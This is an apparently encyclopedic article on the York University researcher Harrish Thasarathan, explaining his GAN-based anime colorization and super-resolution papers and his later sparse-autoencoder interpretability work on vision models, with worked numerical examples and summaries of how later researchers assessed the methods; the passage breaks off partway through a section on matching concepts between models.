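# Harrish Thasarathan: from animation colorization to the interpretability of vision models

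## Career outline and the ideas behind the research

Harrish Thasarathan is a graduate student at York University in Toronto who researches computer vision, the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information from images and video and, increasingly, with generating them. Thasarathan is best known for a contribution to interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they produce their outputs. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding visual patterns, such as "yellow" or "bolts", that several separately trained vision models have in common. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. As an undergraduate, Thasarathan wrote papers about generating images, mostly about coloring animation automatically.

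Thasarathan's first name appears as "Harrish" in the research papers and conference proceedings, and as "Harry" on the personal website.

### Dates and degrees

On that website Thasarathan gives most of the dates that are publicly known:

- May 2018 to January 2020: research fellow in the Imaging Lab at Ontario Tech University in Oshawa, Ontario, working on animation colorization and image editing.
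- May 2020 to August 2021: research assistant in the Visual Computing Lab at the same university, working on models of human movement in 3D.
- 2021: BSc in computer science. The entry has the university's older name, the University of Ontario Institute of Technology.
- After the BSc: master's study in computer science at York University.

By spring 2025 Thasarathan was in the first year of a PhD, and the Bluesky profile lists Thasarathan as a PhD student. The biography on Thasarathan's homepage, however, still reads "a master's student at York University", and the education list there includes an MSc dated 2023.

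The biography is almost certainly out of date. The *Publications* page of the same website lists the 2025 paper, so the site changed in 2025 while the biography stayed the same. The MSc date is less certain. A current master's student has not yet received the degree, so 2023 may have been the expected date when Thasarathan wrote the entry. Nothing outside the homepage confirms the date. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements list an Ontario Graduate Scholarship for Thasarathan, but Ontario gives that award to both master's and doctoral students. The record indicates that master's study came first and a PhD followed, but it doesn't establish when, or whether, York awarded the MSc.

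The publication list has four papers, dated 2019, 2020 and 2025. None is from 2021 to 2024, so the list includes no paper from the work on human movement or from the master's years.

Thasarathan's early papers train networks to make images, while the 2025 paper examines networks that other people have already trained.

### How a GAN trains

The colorization papers use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks with opposed objectives. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated.

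Suppose the task is to color line art, meaning uncolored outline drawings. The generator takes a drawing and produces a colored frame, and the training data contain the real colored frame for comparison. Early in training the discriminator might score the real frame at 0.6 and the generated one at 0.3. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for the discriminator is

loss = −ln D(real) − ln(1 − D(generated)),

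where D is the discriminator's score. Here that comes to 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87. If an update to the discriminator's weights moves the two scores to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.21.

Next, the generator trains while the discriminator's weights stay fixed. The generator's usual loss is −ln D(generated), which is 2.30 at a score of 0.1. Because the discriminator is a differentiable function, the training software can calculate how a small change in each pixel's color would raise the score. It then adjusts the generator's weights to shift the colors in that direction. If the score rises to 0.4, the generator's loss drops to 0.92. The discriminator then trains on the improved fakes, and the two alternate for many thousands of rounds. Ideally, the generated frames end up looking exactly like real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than give every frame a score of 0.5.

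A network trained only to match the real frame pixel by pixel can end up averaging the possible colors, because an outline rarely determines which color is right. Suppose a certain hairstyle is pure red in half the training frames and pure blue in the other half. The single color with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint of the two, a dull purple that appears in no frame. A discriminator quickly learns to score purple hair as fake, which pushes the generator toward one of the real colors.

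Because red hair and blue hair both pass as realistic, a GAN that handles each frame separately can give a character red hair in one frame and blue in the next, which makes the video flicker. Thasarathan's early colorization work adds an extra input to both networks to keep colors steady.

### Activations and concepts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. In *A beautiful puzzle*, a Harvard Gazette interview with Thomas Fel, one of Thasarathan's co-authors, "looking inside" a vision model means working out how its network has learned to represent and combine visual features.

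The research starts from the network's activations. A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 1, −2 and 1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.0. If the function leaves that number unchanged, the neuron's activation for this input is 1.0. A layer of four neurons produces four activations, such as (4, 4, 2, 2) for an image patch that shows the edge of a lemon. Vision models commonly have hundreds of neurons in a layer, and many models produce a separate list of activations for each small patch of the image.

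A human reader would not connect (4, 4, 2, 2) with a lemon. Attribution methods, one family of techniques, avoid this problem by highlighting the regions of an image that most affected the network's output. Thasarathan and colleagues object that such methods show where the network responded but not what it has learned. If the highlighted region is a dog's head, the network might have responded to fur, a snout or the arrangement of the eyes and ears, and the highlighting would be the same in each case.

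Concept-based methods try to identify what a network represents. Thasarathan and colleagues define concepts as abstractions a network captures that go beyond any individual data point. These range from colors and textures to emotions such as horror and ideas such as holidays. Some early work tested for concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, so it could not find any they hadn't thought of. Thasarathan's 2025 paper takes the "open-world" approach, which extracts concepts from the network's activations before people interpret them. A second step then estimates how important each concept is to the model.

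### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several seemingly unrelated concepts. This limits the most direct way of finding concepts, which is to go through the neurons one at a time and collect the images that activate each most strongly. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons.

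A made-up layer with four neurons and eight concepts shows how this can work.

| Concept | Pattern over the four neurons |
|---|---|
| Yellow | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Curves | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Bolts | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Dog face | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Keypad | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
| Brown grass | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Crosses | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Thin wires | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

The first neuron responds to yellow things, curves, bolts and dog faces. Anyone who collected the images that activate it most strongly would see an unrelated mix and might conclude that the neuron is noise. The other three neurons are just as mixed. But when only one concept is present, the four activations together identify it, because each row of the table is different.

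Packing eight concepts into four neurons can lose information. In this layout, the pattern for "keypad" is the exact opposite of the pattern for "yellow", so a yellow keypad with both concepts at equal strength gives (0, 0, 0, 0). This loss hardly matters if yellow keypads are rare. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible concepts are present in any one input.

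### How a sparse autoencoder recovers the concepts

In the lemon patch, yellow is present at strength 3 and curves at strength 1:

3 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, −1, −1) = (4, 4, 2, 2).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that runs this sum in reverse. It takes the four activations and produces a short list of active concepts with their strengths. It also has to be able to rebuild the activations from that list, which is the check that the list has captured what was there. Thasarathan and colleagues use a type called a TopK SAE, from 2024 work by Gao and colleagues, which consists of two equations:

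Z = TopK(W(A − b))

Â = ZD

A is the activations. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from A and multiplies the result by learned weights W, which gives one score per concept. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, producing the code Z. Multiplying Z by the dictionary D, which holds one pattern per concept, gives Â, the rebuilt activations. A dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons, here eight against four, is called "overcomplete".

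For the lemon patch, let K be 2, let the offset be zero, and let the encoder's weights for each concept be a quarter of that concept's pattern. The score for yellow is (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3, and the score for curves is (4 + 4 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1. Bolts, dog face, crosses and thin wires score 0, keypad scores −3, and brown grass scores −1. TopK keeps the two highest scores, so the code is (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the code by the dictionary gives exactly the original patch, (4, 4, 2, 2). A reader couldn't interpret those four numbers directly, but can read the code as yellow with a score of 3 and curves with a score of 1.

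Real activations are less clean than this. Suppose the patch also contains the bolts pattern at strength 0.2, so that the activations are (4.2, 3.8, 2.2, 1.8). The encoder now scores bolts at 0.2, but TopK keeps only two concepts, so it drops bolts and the rebuilt vector is still (4, 4, 2, 2). Each of the four numbers is off by 0.2, for a total squared error of 0.16.

Researchers usually express such errors as an R² score, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in this toy layer is zero, the denominator is 40.16, and R² for this patch is 1 − 0.16/40.16, or 0.996. In practice, researchers calculate R² over a whole dataset. A smaller K gives a simpler description but a worse reconstruction. With K set to 1,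 only yellow would remain, the rebuilt vector would be (3, 3, 3, 3), and R² would fall to 0.896.

So far the dictionary has been given, but in practice nobody knows the patterns in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. It starts with random weights and processes a very large number of activation vectors. After each batch, the training software adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. Because only two entries can be active at a time, low error requires entries that match combinations that recur in the data. Without that limit, eight entries would be more than enough to copy any four numbers, and training could settle on entries that correspond to nothing in particular. The SAE is trained without labels such as "yellow". People name the entries later by looking at the images and image regions where each one is most active.

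### Whether the concepts are the right ones

A good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary is correct. The lemon vector (4, 4, 2, 2) also equals 4 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1, 1). An SAE that had learned those two patterns would rebuild the vector just as exactly, also with two active concepts, but would split the patch into quite different concepts. More data narrows the choice, since one dictionary has to work for every patch, but in practice it doesn't narrow it enough. The summary of a February 2025 paper on large vision models, listed on *Thomas Fel*, Fel's publications page at the research organization FAR.AI, describes SAEs as "highly unstable". The paper's remedy is to restrict dictionary entries to the convex hull of the data, which makes every entry a weighted average of actual data points. A looser version of this constraint matched the best existing methods at reconstruction.

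In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues challenge a more ambitious hope, that SAEs might find the one complete list of a network's basic features. They study language models, but the toy case shows the same problem. A larger dictionary could include (4, 4, 2, 2) itself as a ninth entry and describe the lemon patch with a single concept, "yellow curve", where the smaller one needs two. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether a model "has" a certain concept depends partly on the dictionary someone chose to train.

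This makes it hard to compare models in practice. Two SAEs trained separately on two models may not learn the same concepts. Even when they do, the same concept may be entry 12 in one dictionary and entry 3,007 in the other, so researchers have to match the entries afterward. Thasarathan's 2025 method avoids this step by training all the models' dictionaries together.

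## Image and animation research at Ontario Tech, 2018 to 2021

Thasarathan's three undergraduate papers came out of the Imaging Lab at Ontario Tech. Mehran Ebrahimi co-wrote all three, and Kamyar Nazeri co-wrote two. In 2018, Nazeri and Ebrahimi published work on coloring images with GANs. With Thasarathan, they then moved on to line art, which is harder to color, and to video.

### Coloring line art without flicker

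In a typical anime production, lead artists draw the key frames that fix the main movements, and less experienced artists draw the frames in between. Someone then has to color every frame. In *Automatic Temporally Coherent Video Colorization*, Thasarathan, Nazeri and Ebrahimi (2019) tried to automate the coloring for a series with finished episodes to learn from. Line art tools at the time colored single drawings and often needed color hints from a user, which would be tedious to give for an episode of 3,000 frames.

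Their starting point was pix2pix, a GAN by Phillip Isola and colleagues that translates one kind of image into another. Pix2pix colors each frame separately, so its videos flicker. Thasarathan and colleagues gave the generator a second input:

predicted frame = G(line art, previous color frame).

During training, the previous frame is the true one from the show, except that the software randomly replaces it with a blank image half the time. The generator is trained on blanks because the first frame of a sequence has no predecessor. When it colors a new sequence, it starts from a blank image and then uses each frame it produces as an input for the next. If it makes a character's belt blue in frame 1, it can copy that color in frame 2. It can also copy a wrong color, and the authors acknowledge that any mistake in the first frame also appears in the frames after it.

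The discriminator receives the previous color frame too. The generator trains on a loss with four parts:

loss = 1 × adversarial + 1 × content + 1000 × style + 10 × L1.

- The adversarial part is the usual GAN loss.
- L1 is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true pixel values.
- Content loss compares the activations that the two frames produce in VGG-19, an existing image classification network.
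- Style loss also uses VGG-19, but compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of visual features occur together anywhere in the frame.

The style loss compares textures without regard to where they are in the frame, because a Gram matrix doesn't record position. If one feature has the values (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions and another has (1, 0, 0, 1), their entry in the matrix is the sum of the products at each position, which is 1. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both features leaves the entry at 1.

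Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later used the same style weight of 1000 in *Reference-Based Deep Line Art Video Colorization*. They explained that the raw style values are small, and that multiplying them by 1000 makes them comparable with the GAN loss. The large weight therefore does not mean that style dominates training.

Thasarathan and colleagues also replaced the generator's architecture. Pix2pix uses a U-Net, which shrinks the image, here to a 2×2 grid, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy the earlier, larger versions across to the enlarging half. The team still worried that line art, which is mostly empty, would lose too much information as it shrank. Their generator shrinks the image only twice, from 256×256 to 64×64, and then applies eight residual blocks. A residual block computes x + f(x), so it keeps its input x and learns only a correction f(x).

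### The Dragon Ball results

The data came from two seasons of the anime *Dragon Ball*. The authors trained the network on 84,000 frames and held out just over 15,000 from other episodes. They had no access to the studio's drawings, so they made line art by running the Canny edge detector on finished frames. Canny sometimes misses the dots and lines that stand for the eyes and mouths of distant characters.

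They compared their method with pix2pix on three metrics. The first, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measures pixel error in decibels, and higher is better. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error).

On line art, PSNR rose from 8.74 to 16.03, so the mean squared error fell by a factor of more than five, from about 0.134 to 0.025. The error was still large, with pixels typically off by about 16% of the full range.

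The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. It rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart the generated and real images are in the activations of another classification network, Inception-v3. It fell from 32.46 to 19.12, and lower is better. The authors included FID because images that look wrong to people can still score well on PSNR and SSIM.

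The method also did better on greyscale frames, where FID fell from 20.69 to 9.29 and PSNR rose from 14.15 to 17.38. PSNR rose less there, probably because a greyscale frame already contains the brightness of every pixel.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the previous frame. The pix2pix baseline had no previous frame, but it also used a U-Net instead of residual blocks and lacked the content and style losses. The authors did not test these changes separately. They report that their videos flickered less than the baseline's, but that some flicker remained.

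### Adding an artist's hints

The held-out frames included the last four episodes of the second season, which introduce a new villain. A network trained on earlier episodes cannot determine a new character's colors. The 2019 paper proposed that artists correct such characters by hand and then retrain the network on the corrected frames. In *Artist-Guided Semiautomatic Animation Colorization*, Thasarathan and Ebrahimi (2020) let the artist supply the colors at the start by dragging patches of color onto the drawing.

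To imitate those patches in training, the software divides the true frame into 4×4-pixel patches, averages the color in each, and gives the generator a random 1% of them on a black background. That is about 41 patches at the earlier paper's resolution of 256×256 pixels.

Thasarathan and Ebrahimi also changed how the network learns to keep colors consistent between frames. The new discriminator receives two consecutive drawings and two consecutive color frames, which are either both real or both generated. A pair with mismatched colors should therefore look fake even if each frame would look real by itself. The idea came from *Everybody Dance Now*, a 2018 paper by Caroline Chan and colleagues on video generation. The first colorization paper had cited the same work but used simpler inputs, because Chan's required too much computation for the lab's computers.

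The generator now trained on its own previous output, while the earlier one had trained on the true previous frame. Thasarathan and Ebrahimi write that training on the true frame, in the hope that the network will later learn to copy colors from generated frames, is "not as effective." They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a true frame contains no mistakes, so the generator never trains on the flawed inputs it will get in use.

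They extracted 100,000 frames from each of two series, *Dragon Ball* and the American *Futurama*, for the experiments. The baseline was the earlier approach, conditioned on the true previous frame and given no hints. Each cell below lists the baseline's score first.

| Series and input | FID (lower is better) | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Ball, line art | 19.1 → 8.84 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 16.04 → 19.57 |
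| Dragon Ball, greyscale | 9.29 → 2.48 | 0.78 → 0.90 | 17.4 → 24.9 |
| Futurama, line art | 9.50 → 9.46 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 18.1 → 19.4 |
| Futurama, greyscale | 6.14 → 3.51 | 0.79 → 0.87 | 20.6 → 24.8 |

The new method scores better in every cell, but the FID difference for *Futurama* line art is only 0.04. The authors report no repeated training runs, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the method matters more for anime because Western animation has flatter colors and shading. That can't be the whole explanation, since FID on greyscale *Futurama* frames fell by more than 40%.

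A bigger problem is that the hints come from the true frame. They give the new model about 41 samples of the correct colors that the baseline doesn't get. Because PSNR increases as colors get closer to those in the true frame, some of the improvement must be due to this extra information. The paper doesn't test a model with hints but no sequence discriminator, or one with the discriminator but no hints, so its results don't separate the two effects.

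The hints also require some of the manual work that the first paper's method was meant to remove. At 41 patches a frame, an episode of 3,000 frames would need more than 120,000 patches. Huang, Zhang and Liao (2024) object in *LVCD* that the method's need for dense, consistent hints defeats the purpose of automatic coloring. An artist might manage with far fewer hints, but Thasarathan and Ebrahimi don't report how quality changes with the number of hints.

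Neither colorization paper reports a measurement of flicker, because all three metrics score frames without regard to their order. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is 0.5 throughout. One video shows it as 0.6 in every frame, and another alternates between 0.6 and 0.4. The squared error is 0.01 in every frame of both videos, so both have a PSNR of 20, even though the first is steady and the second flickers. The evidence for consistency in both papers is a few example sequences and the authors' descriptions. Thasarathan mentions building Amazon Mechanical Turk surveys, in which online workers judge how plausible generated images look, but neither paper reports such ratings.

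### Super-resolution with edges first

Nazeri, Thasarathan and Ebrahimi's *Edge-Informed Single Image Super-Resolution*, also from 2019, is about enlarging a small image while recovering detail. They treated this as inpainting, or filling in missing parts of an image. Nazeri, Ebrahimi, Faisal Qureshi and two others had recently developed EdgeConnect, an inpainting method that predicts the missing edges before filling in the colors.

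To double an image's size, the software spaces out the known pixels and leaves empty rows and columns between them, so three of every four pixels are missing. At eight times the size, 63 of every 64 are. Two GANs then work in turn:

1. The first takes a greyscale version of the small image and its Canny edges, both stretched to the target size, and predicts a sharp edge map.
2. The second takes the spaced-out color image and the predicted edges, and fills in the empty pixels.

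The authors train the first GAN, freeze it, and then train the second. Because the spacing happens before the image enters the network, the same architecture works for every enlargement factor. Many competing models need a different architecture for each factor.

Unlike the colorization papers, this one includes a version of the model with only the main idea removed. These are the scores on Set5, a standard test set, at four times the original size:

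| Method | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation (a standard formula, no learning) | 28.42 | 0.810 |
| EDSR (a leading neural network of the time) | 32.62 | 0.898 |
| Nazeri and colleagues, without edges | 24.22 | 0.929 |
| Nazeri and colleagues, full model | 28.59 | 0.965 |

Adding the edges clearly helps Nazeri and colleagues' model, but comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. Across four datasets and three enlargement factors, the full model has the best SSIM in all 12 cases, yet its PSNR is below that of plain bicubic interpolation in 11 of them. Nazeri and colleagues respond that PSNR favors smooth, blurry images, a known weakness of the metric. But their version without edges, which they describe as blurry, also beats EDSR on SSIM while trailing it by 8.4 decibels in PSNR. They took the scores of competing networks from those networks' own papers, so differences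 in how each group prepared images or calculated SSIM might account for part of the gap.

The edge predictions became much less accurate as the enlargement increased. On Celeb-HQ, a set of face photographs, 74% of the predicted edge pixels were correct at double size, but only 23% at eight times. The benefit in PSNR also fell, from 0.79 decibels at double size to 0.10 at eight times.

### Modeling human movement in 3D

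In 2020 Thasarathan moved to the university's Visual Computing Lab to work with Qureshi and Ken Pu on a project described on the homepage as "structured generative models for human locomotion in 3D". The project used motion capture recordings and SMPL, a standard 3D model of the body's surface controlled by a fairly small set of numbers for shape and pose. A movement then becomes a sequence of those numbers, and a network can learn how they change over time. Thasarathan lists two uses for the resulting model: predicting how a movement will continue and editing movements for animation. The work also covered differentiable rendering, which lets researchers calculate how a change in a 3D scene would alter the rendered picture. The homepage lists no results or papers from the project.

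### How later researchers judged the colorization method

Later papers usually call the 2019 method TCVC, after the name of its public code. An unrelated video method, *Temporally Consistent Video Colorization with Deep Feature Propagation and Self-regularization Learning* (2021), has the same abbreviation.

In *Line Art Correlation Matching Feature Transfer Network for Automatic Animation Colorization*, a 2021 paper from the video company iQIYI, Zhang, Wang and colleagues credit Thasarathan's team with the first study of coloring sequences of sketches. They also point out a weakness in the team's network, which receives the earlier color frame and the new drawing stacked on top of each other. If a character's arm has moved between the two, the arm's colors in the earlier frame line up with background in the new drawing and mislead the network there.

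Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on Hayao Miyazaki's films, giving each one the true first frame as its color reference. For the next frame, TCVC had a PSNR of 23.73, compared with 28.59 for pix2pix and 30.24 for their own method. Forty frames from the reference, TCVC and pix2pix were nearly level at 20.43 and 20.95. TCVC had easily beaten pix2pix in 2019, when pix2pix had no reference frame. TCVC's residual blocks and extra losses may therefore have contributed less to the 2019 result than its use of the previous frame did. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the iQIYI team used different films and extracted the line art differently.

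Other critics focus on TCVC's use of each output frame as input for the next. Shi and colleagues warn that an error in one frame affects all later ones, and they tested this on *Dragon Ball* itself. After fine-tuning on 32 short sequences from the series, TCVC had a mean squared error of 0.0282 on eight-frame clips and 0.0584 on full-length ones. Their own method, which matches each drawing to fixed reference frames, was far more accurate, but its error also nearly doubled, from 0.0073 to 0.0138. Longer clips are harder for both methods, so the increase alone doesn't prove that errors accumulate.

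Huang and colleagues provide much better evidence. They retrained TCVC with its official code and ran it in two ways, once with its own previous output as the reference and once with the clip's first frame throughout. They also measured consistency over time. Their software takes the motion between two frames of the original animation, shifts the generated frame by that motion, and checks how far the result differs from the next generated frame. Dividing by the same figure for the original gives a score of 1 for a video as steady as the original, and higher scores for less steady ones. Fréchet video distance (FVD) is a version of FID for whole videos. These are the results on four Miyazaki films:

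| Method | PSNR | FVD (lower is better) | Consistency (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCVC, previous output as reference | 11.78 | 779 | 1.88 |
| TCVC, first frame as reference | 17.95 | 217 | 1.36 |
| LVCD, Huang and colleagues' method | 24.55 | 40 | 1.08 |

This test comes from a paper on a competing method, but the first two rows compare TCVC only with itself. On clips that averaged about 59 frames, the feature meant to keep colors steady made them less steady than referring back to the first frame did. However, when the first frame is the reference, characters who have moved far from their starting positions leave ghostly traces.

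Some criticism applies less to the 2019 method. TCVC can start from a blank image if it has trained on earlier episodes of the same show, although *AniDoc* (Meng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes TCVC and its successors for all needing a colored first frame for every clip, whereas studio colorists usually get only a character design. Meng and colleagues also found that line art extracted by neural networks in some later studies contains faint traces of the original colors, which a colorization model can learn to recover. The 2019 training data should largely avoid this leak because the Canny detector produces plain black-and-white edges, even if its lines look less like an artist's.

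Newer systems have mostly replaced GANs with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many generate a group of frames together. *AnimeColor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TCVC as achieving short-term consistency at the risk of accumulating errors. *Uni-Animator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent diffusion systems still flicker when characters move quickly.

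## Graduate study at York University and the collaborators there

At York, Thasarathan joined the Computational Vision and Imaging Lab. Thasarathan's homepage lists Konstantinos (Kosta) Derpanis, an associate professor of computer science, as supervisor. Derpanis's academic homepage lists a master's degree and a PhD from York, followed by a postdoctoral position at the University of Pennsylvania.

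The 2025 paper lists the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, as Thasarathan's second affiliation. In it, Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge support from the institute and from Vision: Science to Applications (VISTA), a federally funded program at York that supported both Thasarathan and Derpanis. Thasarathan's other funding was the Ontario Graduate Scholarship.

Thasarathan's stated interests changed at York. Thasarathan's homepage lists deep learning for computer vision, computer graphics and computational photography, which fit the undergraduate work on animation. The later Bluesky profile lists interpretability. Thasarathan has not publicly explained the change. Derpanis's stated interests also changed, from only computer vision and deep learning on the academic homepage to a list that adds generative AI and interpretability on a newer personal site, *#KostasThoughts*.

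Thasarathan's publication list has a gap from 2021 to 2024. There is little evidence of what work Thasarathan did in those years, and web searches turn up no master's thesis from York. Thasarathan's future co-authors on the 2025 paper published several papers on finding concepts during that time.

Matthew Kowal did a PhD in the same lab under Derpanis. Thomas Fel worked at Brown University and an AI institute in Toulouse, and later at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The 2025 paper also lists Fel and Kowal at Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, but the project page lists FAR.AI instead of Goodfire. Julian Forsyth, the second author, contributed as an undergraduate and is listed at York. FAR.AI's author page for him lists no other publications.

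### Splitting activations into concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extracted concepts from image classifiers, one class at a time. They start with all the images that a network labels as, say, "chain saw". Wrongly labeled images stay in, since the aim is to explain the network's decisions, including its mistakes. The software cuts random crops from these images, records the activations for each crop, and looks for two smaller matrices that satisfy

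A ≈ UWᵀ.

A holds the activations, with one row per crop. W holds the concept patterns, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. The method is called non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) because U and W can't contain negative numbers.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and NMF has found the patterns (1, 1, 0) for "saw blade" and (0, 1, 1) for "tree trunk". A crop with activations (2, 3, 1) then contains two parts blade and one part trunk. An earlier method, ACE, used k-means clustering, which puts each piece of an image into exactly one cluster, so it would assign this crop to "saw blade" and miss the trunk.

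In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, which the authors interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in the network's "shovel" images, which often show people clearing snow. The authors also tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images, and found a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

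Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the existing extraction methods all solve this same factorization problem under different constraints. They compared three of them on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the code | Instability |
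|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Patterns at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | One concept per input | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Instability is how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. NMF comes second in all three columns, and the authors chose it as the best compromise. They list the sparse autoencoder as a fourth case of the same problem but don't include it in this comparison. Thasarathan and colleagues later chose the sparse autoencoder over clustering methods because it trains by gradient descent, which they say makes it more scalable.

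The second half of the unifying paper is about importance, or how much each concept affects the classifier's answer. A photograph of a St. Bernard might produce a strong "grass" concept that has no effect on that answer. To detect this, the software varies the amount of each concept and measures the change in the class score.

The calculation is easiest in the last layer before the output, where the score is a weighted sum. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 2 and −1, for a score of 6. Removing the first leaves 1, and then removing the second leaves −1. No other order lowers the score as fast. Fel and colleagues prove that in this layer four common attribution methods always find the best order.

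They also used importance scores to explain individual errors. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images, and the network labeled an orange as a lemon because its peel looked similar.

The 2025 paper cites this work as its reason for using final-layer activations. The work only partly supports that choice, because its tests comparing layers used ResNet50, a convolutional network. The three models in the 2025 paper are vision transformers, and only one of them was trained as a classifier.

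### Making a picture of a concept

If the image crops that most activate a concept all show dogs on lawns, the concept could represent either dogs or grass. Feature visualization avoids this ambiguity by generating a new image and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the concept's activation. On large networks, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the concept strongly but means nothing to a person.

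Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a remedy called MACO. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude r and a phase φ:

z = r·e^(iφ).

The magnitude is the strength of the wave, and the phase determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and changes only the phases. In one dimension, a wave of magnitude 2 and phase φ is 2 cos(x + φ). Changing φ slides the wave sideways, but its peaks stay at 2. So the software can line up waves to form an edge or an eye, but it can't strengthen the finest waves to make noise. Earlier psychology experiments had found that people recognize objects mainly from phase, so MACO can still change the part that matters more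 for recognition.

The authors generated images for 500 ImageNet classes and tested other classifiers on them. EfficientNet assigned 88% of the images made from a network called FlexiViT to the intended class, compared with 25% for an older method by Chris Olah and colleagues, which optimizes the magnitudes too.

They also ran an experiment with 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate a given unit more. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than people who had seen Olah's. Olah's images gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualizations.

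However, a MACO image isn't the input that activates a unit most strongly. The method also adds noise and crops the image at random during optimization, which makes the results look more natural. When the authors removed both steps, the target's activation rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. They warn that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, showing it might require magnitudes that no ordinary photograph has.

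MACO works on any direction in a network's activations, so Fel and colleagues also used it to draw CRAFT's concepts. The 2025 paper uses it to draw a shared concept once for each model.

### Linking concepts across layers

CRAFT can break a concept into parts by factorizing an earlier layer, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) does this by turning a trained network into a graph, with concepts as the nodes and weighted links between layers.

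To find a layer's concepts, the software divides each image into regions with similar activations, then clusters similar regions from different images. To weigh a link from an early concept to a later one, it takes three steps:

1. It trains a linear classifier to separate the early concept's regions from random images. This gives a direction in the early layer that points toward the concept.
2. It calculates which changes in the early layer would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept.
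3. It compares the two directions. The better they line up, the more the early concept contributes to the later one.

In VGG16, an older image classifier, the graph for "tow truck" links "wheels" and "asphalt" in the eighth layer to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. Near the output, the background of roads and trees strongly influences the answer, as do the trucks themselves. The authors checked the graph's weights against the network's behavior and found that images with stronger paths through the graph tended to get higher scores for the class. But each graph describes a single network, so it can't show that two networks share a concept.

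### Matching concepts between models

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) came from an internship at Toyota Research Institute. Kowal, Dave and colleagues, again including Derpanis, looked for concepts that several video models share. They studied four models: one that tracks objects even when hidden, two versions of VideoMAE (one trained to classify actions, the other without labels), and InternVideo, which learned from videos and images paired with text.

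They first extracted concepts from each model separately. Ordinary NMF doesn't work on these models because their activations can be negative, so the authors used a variant that allows negative inputs. They also needed a new measure of importance, because if two concepts carry the same information, removing either one changes little and both look unimportant. The software therefore scores concepts by removing large random sets of them thousands of times and averaging the effect on performance. Deleting the lowest-scoring third of one model's attention heads, the units that the concepts came from, raised its accuracy on six types of spill from 37.1% to 41.4%.

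Only then did they match concepts between models. Earlier work by Amil Dravid and colleagues had matched single neurons, but Kowal and colleagues compared whole concepts by where they are active in the same videos:

R = (positions where all the concepts are active) / (positions where at least one is active).

Suppose a concept in model A and a concept in model B are each active in 10 positions and share 6 of them. Together they cover 14 positions, so R is 6/14, or 0.43. If a concept from model C is active in 5 of the 6 shared positions and in 5 new ones, all three overlap in 5 positions and together cover 19, so R falls to 5/19, or 0.26.

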